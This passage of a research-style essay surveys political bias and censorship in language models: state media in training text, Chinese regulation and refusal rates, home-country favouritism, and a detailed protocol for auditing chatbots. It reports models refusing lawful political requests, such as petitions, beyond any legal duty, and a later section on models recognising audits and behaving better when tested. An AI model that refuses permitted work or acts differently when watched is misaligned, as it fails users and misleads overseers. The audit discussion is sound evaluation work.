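People might also avoid a subject because they expect a disapproving reply from the model or expect the company to keep a record, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The Chinese women interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) used a companion chatbot that could reply "Please don't say that" and then cut off the conversation. One of them had learned to avoid banned words, though she seems to have changed her wording rather than given up the subject. Those conversations were also intimate rather than political.

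Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some states, but they still used chatbots actively and often trusted them. Worry about censorship is therefore not good evidence that people have stopped asking chatbots questions.

Research on surveillance gives more reason to worry about records. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which models when people hide their dissent, notes that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about US online surveillance, although neither the rules nor the penalties had changed. After Hong Kong's national security law introduced new penalties, Twitter users there deleted old posts and moved away from political subjects.

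A chatbot's refusal carries no penalty, so its disapproval alone will probably silence few people. A stored conversation is closer to the Wikipedia case, especially where users think the authorities might read it. Researchers could test this by reminding a random half of users that the company keeps their conversations, then comparing what the two halves ask about.

### From a measured shift to a harm in public debate

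Suppose a writing assistant shifted views of the immigration bill as much as the one in the 2023 experiment shifted views of social media, raising support among its users from 35% to 45%. If one resident in ten used it, support across the town would rise by one percentage point. That could decide a close vote but would otherwise be hard to notice. Naaman said in Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

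The real-world effect could well be smaller. The assistant in that experiment supported its assigned side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested, which is probably a stronger bias than most products have. Participants had little at stake and heard nothing from the other side between writing the post and answering the survey. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only right after the conversation, so the changes may have faded within days.

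Years of use could also have a larger effect than a single session. Older media may be the best comparison. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, so biased sources can affect real elections even when viewers know a channel's politics.

Not every change of opinion is a harm, and expression can suffer even when nobody's opinion changes. The student whose reasoning Claude reversed still held the original view, and so does someone whose post a platform wrongly removes. Experiments that measure only attitudes would miss both cases.

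## Can a government's restrictions reach users in other countries through a model?

A government's speech laws normally stop at its border, but a language model can carry their effects abroad in three ways. The model's training text may include state-controlled media. The law may require developers to prevent the model from giving certain answers. A model trained to be careful may also come to treat criticism of a repressive government as dangerous, even though nobody wanted that.

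Suppose a woman who has moved from Shanghai to Toronto asks a chatbot to help her organise a petition to Shanghai's city government, and it refuses. If it refuses because a regulator made the company block such requests, that is censorship in the strict sense, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) defines as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". If the refusal is an unintended result of training, no state has restricted her. She gets no help in either case, but a state has to justify its restriction under human rights law, whereas the developer is responsible for finding and correcting an unintended refusal.

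### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined this question in six studies, five of them about China. They first searched a large public collection of training text for wording from newspaper articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted and from articles in an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with this state material, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

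Companies keep their training text secret, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases typical of the state material, and the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly. This rate was at least as high as the rate for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general, which suggests that the models' training text included the state material.

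To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues further trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news about the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did training on ordinary Chinese web pages. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of commercial models, which are trained on a much larger mix of text.

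Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with both translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was not about China. A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to favour the government more in its own language than in English. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the main results with the newest models available at publication.

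The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and people with no connection to the state may also write more warmly about a country in its own language. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". If they are right, the woman in Toronto could get a more favourable account of Shanghai's government in Chinese than her neighbour gets in English, even though the American company providing the model never intended the difference. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also warns that information controls aimed at people in China can reach the diaspora.

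State media make up a larger share of training text in Uyghur and Belarusian than in Chinese. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in two public collections of training text. State outlets, which here include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Governments control the content of the outlets behind 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, so controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages.

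State media make up less than 1% of English pages, but the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise mainly to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, which independent outlets did much more than controlled ones. Public broadcasters that block these programs to protect their work may therefore be increasing the government-controlled share of the state media pages collected.

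State media can also reach a model after training, through its search tool. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles to read, then asked them who owns disputed territories. The articles moved the models' answers towards the publishing country's claims, and English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect. When the models read articles from all the claimants, their answers in different languages agreed more but were no more accurate when judged against Wikipedia.

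Developers can filter state propaganda out of training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European developer that removed Russian state propaganda on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves the web one-sided. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which governments' media to remove.

### What Chinese law requires and how Chinese models answer

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions. After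 a campaign in 2025, it reported that companies had improved at blocking such content.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, up to 100 times each. These are the results in Chinese:

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% to 60% | 0% to 3% |
| Length | Generally shorter, even without the refusals | Generally longer |
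| Completely inaccurate answers | About 8% to 22% | 6% to 10% (OpenAI's models only) |

The gap is clearest in refusals. It is less consistent in accuracy, because two of the Chinese models were about as accurate as OpenAI's, while DeepSeek was the least accurate. Some errors are hard to explain as caution, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

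Pan and Xu found that who built the model mattered more than the language of the question, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese training text were the main cause of the gap. Training text could still explain some of it, since decades of censorship have removed much of what a model might otherwise learn. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology is not the main cause either. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, came out before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the law having an effect, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

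Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities.

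The models also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government (54% against 24%). Avoiding criticism of the government would not explain a refusal to help organise a rally in its favour. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors there are also more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

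Counting only refusals understates the problem in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of the Chinese-language answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) counts propaganda and factual errors separately. Reviewers who read answers to sensitive questions in Chinese found the Chinese Communist Party's framing in 94% of those from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek. They also found factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's answers.

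Some of the blocking happens outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) intercepted the data that five Chinese chatbots sent to users' computers. Separate filters blocked questions, search results and finished answers, and in some cases nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer before the service withheld it. Blocking by a separate filter is better evidence of a deliberate restriction than a refusal by the model is, because a refusal could also result from one-sided training text.

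### Whether the restrictions travel with the model

A filter on a company's own website does not affect someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. This may be why *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed from other models on China-related questions, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not.

Restrictions in a model's parameters can reach users in other countries, though further training can weaken them. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. The study was qualitative and funded by a Swedish defence agency, and "completely free" is a demanding standard. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model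 that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a new model derived from it that said there was.

Both can be right, because the outcome depends on what the second developer does. Users may not be able to check whether a product is built on a Chinese open model, since the licences of these models often let a company build on one without naming it.

The effect also depends on the user's language. In *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An earlier evaluation by the centre found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over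 DeepSeek* (2025). The centre belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but its finding about language fits the academic work. Foreign users who write in Chinese are probably the most affected, though the refusals Liu and colleagues counted in English show that others are affected too.

### Caution without a legal duty

Four American models also treated China differently in the test by Liu and colleagues, refusing 23% of the requests about it and none about a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board found a similar gap for material critical of restrictive governments in general. American companies have no obvious legal duty to refuse to help someone in Toronto petition the Shanghai government.

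Post-training is a plausible explanation. Developers teach models to decline requests that could get somebody hurt, and a request to draft a petition in a country that jails organisers may look like one. The model would then refuse more often when the government is harsher, which would protect the harshest governments most from criticism. But the evidence for this path is weaker than for the other two, because it consists mostly of refusals that the law does not explain. Chinese state media in the training text could also contribute.

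In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models help with influence campaigns, ten of nineteen models treated claims critical of China much like other political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving claims critical of China and 70% of requests involving harmless claims. A model can therefore be cautious about politics without giving China special protection.

### Do models favour their home countries?

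If governments shaped the models built under their laws, those models might rate their home countries too favorably. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, which relies on expert assessments.

All six models rated countries too harshly compared with the index. DeepSeek gave 71% of countries a lower score than the index did, and ChatGPT gave 97% a lower score, though the paper's abstract puts the highest figure at 93%. The models underrated the freest countries most, with the gap widening by about 2.5 points for every 10 points higher a country scored on the index's 100-point scale.

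Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries report threats to the press, while repressive governments suppress such reports, so the training text contains more bad news about freer countries. If so, a government can improve how a model portrays it by suppressing criticism, even without publishing propaganda. But a model that kept its ratings near the middle of the scale would also underrate the freest countries most, regardless of its training text.

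Five of the six models rated their home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. The advantage was 11.5 points for DeepSeek, 9.5 for Google's Gemini, 9.2 for Qwen, 8.1 for ChatGPT and 1.9 for Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. The paper is inconsistent about the sixth, France's Mistral. A model with this advantage could still rate its home country below the index, but DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above it. Home favouritism alone is poor evidence of state pressure, because Gemini's advantage for the United States was about as large as Qwen's for China, even though no American law requires a chatbot to praise the American press.

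The Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review's *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports more mixed results. Four models rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several policy areas. Mistral did not rate France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi. DeepSeek's answers may reflect Western news in its training text as well as Chinese restrictions, which would explain both results.

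### What is known about where a lean comes from

Researchers can directly examine the origins of a model's political bias only when its developer publishes the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had language models label samples of the English text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

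About 5% of the documents in the bulk text were political, and among these there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training text, available only for OLMo 3, had a smaller share of political documents but leaned further left, with ratios of 4.5 to 1 in one set and 6.3 to 1 in another. In a check against human labels, the classifier missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

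Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was 0.91 before post-training, the stage that teaches a model how to answer, and 0.96 afterward, so the model's lean was mostly in place before that stage.

This is a correlation across eight issues in small models, so it does not show that changing the training text would change the answers. But together with the experiment by Waight and colleagues, it suggests that training text can make a model politically biased without any instruction from a company or a state.

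### What outside tests cannot establish about intent

Liu and colleagues could rule out one innocent explanation for the Chinese models' refusals, that the models mistook criticism for organising. When asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as involving no organising, yet the models often refused both kinds of request. At least three explanations remain, and each can produce the same refusal. Developers may be acting cautiously under vague rules, safety training may have carried over to requests it wasn't meant to cover, or the training text may be one-sided.

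In the Harvard study, when researchers asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its written reasoning often mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its answer then left them out. If the reasoning is accurate, the model had learned a rule to avoid these topics, but this does not show who wrote the rule or why.

Documents are the best evidence of intent. In its Measures, the Chinese government states what it wants, and its regulator has publicly described making companies change their models. Colville and colleagues also cite Chinese officials and scholars who see AI as a tool for winning over foreign audiences. These documents show that the Chinese government restricts models on purpose and has ambitions abroad, but they do not show that it meant to stop a particular petition in Toronto. There may be no such documents for American models that refuse the same petition. Tracing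 either refusal to a government would require the developer's training records or an official order, neither of which appears in the model's answer.

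## How would one audit compare these harms across models?

Most audits measure only one form of bias. They differ in the models, requests and dates they cover, so nobody can combine their results to find out, for example, whether the models that refuse the fewest requests also omit the most from their answers. To compare these harms, one audit would have to send the same requests to every model in the same period and measure all four forms of bias in the answers.

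Suppose a town council has to choose a chatbot for its help desk before parliament votes on an immigration bill. The council needs to know what harm each chatbot could do, to whom and how often.

### From a right to a measurement

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, October 2025) connects a model's behaviour to particular human rights. Its three-stage framework builds on the UN's Guiding Principles.

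Auditors start by choosing a task. They look at how people use models in some field, trace how the output reaches the public, and pick tasks that are common and could do serious harm. They then design measures of three things:

- scale, meaning how severe the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and whether it falls on particular groups
- likelihood, meaning how often it happens

Finally, they judge what the measurements mean for each right and whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. Repair depends on the organisation using the model, not on the model's output.

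Raman and colleagues tried the framework on political journalism. They chose headline writing because newsrooms already use models for it and many readers read only the headline. They used 14 news articles about a 2024 debate in which Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models wrote headlines for the articles in response to 12 differently worded instructions.

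For access to information, the researchers sorted the headlines by whether they corrected the claim explicitly ("falsely claims"), implicitly ("debunked claims") or not at all. These categories measure scale, and the share of headlines in each measures likelihood. For scope, they counted how many uncorrected headlines named the group, since a falsehood about Haitians does Haitians extra harm. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

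| Model | Explicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that name the ethnic group | All headlines that do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

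Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude corrected the claim best but increased the scope of the harm when it failed to correct it. The second finding looks less serious in the last column because Claude failed so rarely that few of its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and increased the scope of the harm. Small differences in the table mean little because the keyword rules used to produce it matched human labels only 79% of the time. "No correction" also includes some headlines that never repeat the claim, such as one about how the mayor of another Ohio town was managing its growing Haitian population.

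To assess effects on freedom of thought, the researchers compared the slant of each model's headline with that of the newspaper's own on a left-to-right scale. The models amplified the original slant significantly in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini amplified it most often (5.8%) and Claude least (0.5%). All five models named the ethnic group much more often than the newspapers had. The researchers also measured how closely headlines followed the article and how much they varied across instructions.

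They then rated the overall risk to each right:

| Right | Scale | Scope | Likelihood | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium | Limited |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High | Limited |

This last stage is the weakest. The framework sets no thresholds for "medium" or "high", and a "high" rating for the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought is hard to reconcile with rates of 3.0% and 0.2%. The rating presumably reflects how often the models named Haitians, which is only indirect evidence of interference with anyone's opinions.

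The case study also covers only one false claim by one politician, so it measures how models handle misinformation but not whether they treat political sides unequally. An auditor could add a comparable false claim from the other side and check whether the models correct both equally often. With that addition, the framework is a good starting point for the council, because it requires auditors to specify the harm before they choose a metric.

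### A protocol in eight steps

1. Choose tasks that people really bring to chatbots, such as writing a leaflet, asking whether the bill is a good idea or summarising a debate.
2. Write matched versions of each request that differ only in political side, language, country or what the user reveals about themselves.
3. Send every request to the finished product as well as the bare model.
4. Use many wordings, and repeat some of them in new conversations.
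5. Score refusal, framing, omission and the distribution of answers separately.
6. Check the judges against people of different politics.
7. Publish the prompts, answers, dates and model versions.
8. Repeat the audit after each major update.

IssueBench offers a good way to find realistic tasks. Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations and narrowed them to 8,700 requests for help with writing about political issues. Four graduate students then turned these into 3,916 templates, keeping original misspellings such as "poeem".

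For the matched versions, an auditor could borrow from Liu and colleagues. One of their requests is for a newspaper opinion piece about the government's rules on online speech. In different versions, the user supports or opposes the rules, and the city is in China, Australia or an invented country. The invented country shows how a model handles the task when it knows nothing about the government.

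Five tasks, two sides, three languages, four countries and three descriptions of the user make 360 combinations. The auditor does not need a full sample for each one, because every answer counts towards the comparison of the two sides, whatever its language. But to support a claim about one language, such as that a chatbot is biased only in Polish, the auditor needs a full sample in that language.

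*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that read images as well as text, shows how to keep scores separate. Judges record whether the model refused, whether the answer contains the facts the researchers listed in advance for that question, and whether it adopts the state's framing. When an answer fails on facts, the judges also record whether it left something out or made something up. They also note the answer's length and whether it switched languages, which can be a way to avoid a question. The auditor calculates the distribution of answers afterwards from all the answers together, so it needs no separate judgement.

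### Why the product needs its own test

Testing bare models is easier, but it can rank the products wrongly. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the API, the connection software developers use. They compared seven systems on nine tests of ability, social bias and sycophancy.

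Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. The correlation between the API and website rankings of the systems averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). None of the tests was specifically about politics, but political answers depend on the same instructions and filters.

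An auditor cannot simply correct for the gap between a model's API and its chat product, because the gap's direction varies. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), three of four models were more sycophantic in the product, but on one measure DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API (82.3%) than in the product (43.0%). In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. Adding a product's system instructions to the bare model does not solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulating copies, the average accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

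Their method is a good example for step 3. They used a fresh browser and a new chat for every trial, switched off memory, and sent each prompt to the website and the API within seconds of each other to avoid an update in between. They still could not confirm that the website and the API ran the same version. Fresh accounts also lack the stored history that shapes a regular user's answers, so the auditor should add some accounts with a realistic history.

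The gap can also change from one round of tests to the next. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In a later round it still scored 75 through the API, but mostly zero on the web. Auditors should therefore publish every result with its date and how they accessed the model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a public website that does this. It charts how often moderation systems flag Wikipedia articles on each subject, and links every result to the exact version of the article.

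### Judges and people of different politics

The test described earlier, which plants known slants in leaflets, checks whether a judge model detects bias equally well on both sides. Step 6 adds human raters. Supporters and opponents of the bill would score the same sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The auditor would report how often the judge agrees with each group, because an overall rate could hide that it agrees more often with one of them.

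A biased judge can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a chatbot writes poor leaflets 20% of the time for each side, and the judge correctly identifies all of them. But the judge wrongly marks down 10% of the good leaflets for the bill and 2% of the good leaflets against it. The chatbot will seem to fail supporters 28% of the time and opponents 21.6% of the time. Collecting more leaflets would only make this false gap of 6.4 points look more certain.

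### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the council wants to know whether a chatbot refuses one side more often than the other. It expects refusal rates of around 20% and wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of independent prompts for each side:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the difference:

n = 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 1,024

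With 1,024 prompts per side, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The multiplier of 16 is rounded up from 15.7, which would give about 1,005 prompts per side.

The formula assumes that every answer adds new information, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much this matters:

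design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of repeats, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The council now needs 1,024 × 4.2, or about 4,300 responses per side.

Those 4,300 responses come from 860 prompts. Repeating each prompt five times saves the auditor from writing 164 prompts but adds more than 3,000 responses. To measure a gap, it is usually better to write more prompts, and the auditor can repeat a smaller selection to see how much the answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the model's randomness as a shortcut because that changes the behaviour under test. For example, a chatbot that backs the bill 60% of the time might then back it every time.

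Ignoring the correlation makes results look too precise. In this example, the margin of error would be about half its true size. On one real test with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Matching the requests reduces the number needed, because a subject that draws refusals for one side often draws them for the other. If the correlation between the two versions is 0.5, the council needs 512 pairs instead of 1,024 prompts per side. (Miller's own example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.) Detecting a 5-point difference between two chatbots' gaps takes twice as many independent prompts per side as detecting a 5-point gap in one chatbot, because each gap has its own uncertainty.

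### Mixed models in plain words

Some topics draw more refusals than others whichever side the user takes, and so do some wordings. A mixed model is a statistical formula, not a language model, that separates these influences from the effect of the political side. It works like adjusting exam marks for strict and lenient examiners:

log-odds of refusal = starting level + effect of side + adjustments for the language model, topic and prompt

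The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of refusal, a scale on which effects can be added. Fitting the formula estimates all the adjustments together and keeps those based on little data close to the average, which limits how much one strange prompt can distort the result.

The Oversight Board's odds ratio of 8.63 comes from a mixed model in which the estimated effect of restrictive speech laws was 2.16 on the log-odds scale. This single estimate covers ten language models, including the two that never refused to write critical material. The council's auditor should let the effect of side differ between language models, since the audit is meant to compare them.

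Statistical correction cannot make up for having too few jurisdictions or models. The Board's 13,524 responses cover only ten jurisdictions, and more questions about the same ten would add little. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of correction. With 11 to 20 language models as the groups, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

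Comparing many models also produces false alarms by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and four scores for each pair make 180 comparisons. Even if all the models were equally good, about nine comparisons would seem to show a difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair, including those an auditor might prefer not to report.

### Two invented models with the same score

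Suppose the audit produces these results for leaflets about the bill. Both models are invented.

| | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write for the bill | 30% | 0% |
| Refuses to write against the bill | 30% | 0% |
| Share of supporters' arguments in finished leaflets | 60% | 30% |
| Share of opponents' arguments in finished leaflets | 60% | 60% |

The council might want one number, so the auditor averages each model's helpfulness score, which is the percentage of requests it fulfils, and its evenness score, which is 100 minus the omission gap. Model A gets (70 + 100) / 2 = 85, and Model B gets (100 + 70) / 2 = 85. The ranking depends on the weights, since A wins by 90 to 80 if evenness counts double, and B wins by the same margin if helpfulness does.

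The residents would notice a large difference between the two models. If each side has ten main arguments and a refusal counts as zero, supporters and opponents who ask model A for a leaflet both get an average of 4.2 of their side's arguments. With model B, supporters get an average of 3 and opponents get 6, so supporters are better off with A and opponents with B.

The harms also differ because people notice a refusal but not a missing argument. A council whose residents have other sources of help might reasonably choose A. The choice is harder for a council that mainly serves people without such help, because B helps everyone but not equally.

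The auditor should therefore publish every score for each side, along with the weights used in any overall ranking. Raman and colleagues also warn against reducing their measurements to a single score. They add that companies could use the framework to look responsible without changing anything, which would be easier if they could advertise one favorable score.

### Detecting deliberate steering

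After the council has chosen a chatbot, its provider could change the hidden instructions to favour one side. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a method for detecting such changes from outputs alone:

1. Ask several open questions about a subject, many times each, and keep the answers as a baseline.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, average each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are.
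4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches at random and measure again, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles make the batches as different as they really were, chance is an unlikely explanation.

They tested the method by adding religious or political slants to the system instructions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some instructions told the model to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it, and the questions were about politics in general. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 altered cases and raised five false alarms in 196 unaltered ones.

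These results show that the method detects changes in instructions very well, but not that it can identify political steering. Even correcting a typo in the instructions can trigger it. The method does not show which political side a change favored. It also needs a baseline from before the change, so it would miss a slant that the developer introduced before release. Kröger and Barkett did not test changes to training or search tools.

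The method works best as an alarm for changes in a model's answers. The council could run it every week, although with a 5% threshold it should expect two or three false alarms a year for each subject. It could ask about gardening as a comparison, since an ordinary update would probably change those answers as well as the ones about the bill. If only the political answers changed, the auditor would run the full protocol to find out how. Even if the protocol found a clear slant, it would not establish the motive behind it.

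### Models that recognise a test

A model might recognise an audit and answer more carefully than it does for ordinary users. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was likely to be asking a survey question, they usually described a researcher or pollster. Realistic requests, including ones with misspellings, make an audit harder to recognise. The auditor can also ask the same question in a survey format and in an ordinary message. If the model is more even-handed in the survey, it may have recognised the test, although the format could also explain the difference.

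If the auditor publishes the prompts, developers can train their models on them. The auditor could publish each round's prompts only after the round ends, and use new ones from the same templates in the next round. A model that does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

### What access auditors need

Outside auditors currently have to choose between testing a model through its API, which is fast but leaves out the product, and testing the product itself, which is slow and may breach the company's terms of service. Those terms can forbid automated use even for research. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 requests every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, collecting the 8,600 responses in the council's comparison of two sides would take about a week for each chatbot.

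Neither kind of access shows what happens between the user and the model, such as how the product picks a model version or edits an answer. Auditors would learn much more if companies allowed automated testing, labelled each answer with the exact model version, and let auditors switch off the product's instructions, search tool and filters one at a time. They could then tell, for example, whether a slant came from the model or from the pages it found.

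A company that gives auditors special access could show them something different from what users get. Wang and colleagues cite research that found this kind of mismatch in data that social media platforms supplied. Auditors should repeat part of every test through ordinary accounts that the company cannot identify.

### What no audit of outputs can measure

Even with perfect access to a chatbot's answers, an auditor would not know how many people are affected. Suppose a million people ask whether the bill is a good idea and 5% get a slanted answer, while a thousand ask for a satirical poem about the minister and half get a refusal. The refusal rate is ten times as high, but the slanted answers reach 50,000 people and the refusals only 500. Only the company has records of what people ask, so without its help an auditor has to partly guess Raman and colleagues' scope and likelihood.

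Outputs also do not show how people react to an answer or who has stopped asking. If supporters of the bill stop using the help desk after one refusal, the audit will miss the leaflets they would otherwise have requested.

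## Do rules against biased AI protect expression or restrict it?

A government that wants less political bias in language models has to decide, or have someone else decide, which answers are biased. That decision can restrict expression. Suppose a ministry promoting an immigration bill could fine chatbot companies for "distorted" answers about it. Companies would have reason to make their models' answers more favorable to the bill, even if no official asked them to.

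### Three American measures

The US federal government has taken three steps against what it considers ideological bias in AI. The first was Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. Vendors can be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system instructions.

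The White House budget office issued guidance on the order on December 11, 2025, telling agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors about their models.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is mainly about state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI, and in particular to address state laws that require companies to alter models' truthful outputs. The order's example was Colorado's AI Act, which made companies responsible for avoiding discriminatory results. In May 2026 Colorado replaced that act with a lighter law based on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The state's attorney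 general has agreed not to enforce either version for now, while a federal lawsuit continues, according to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law*.

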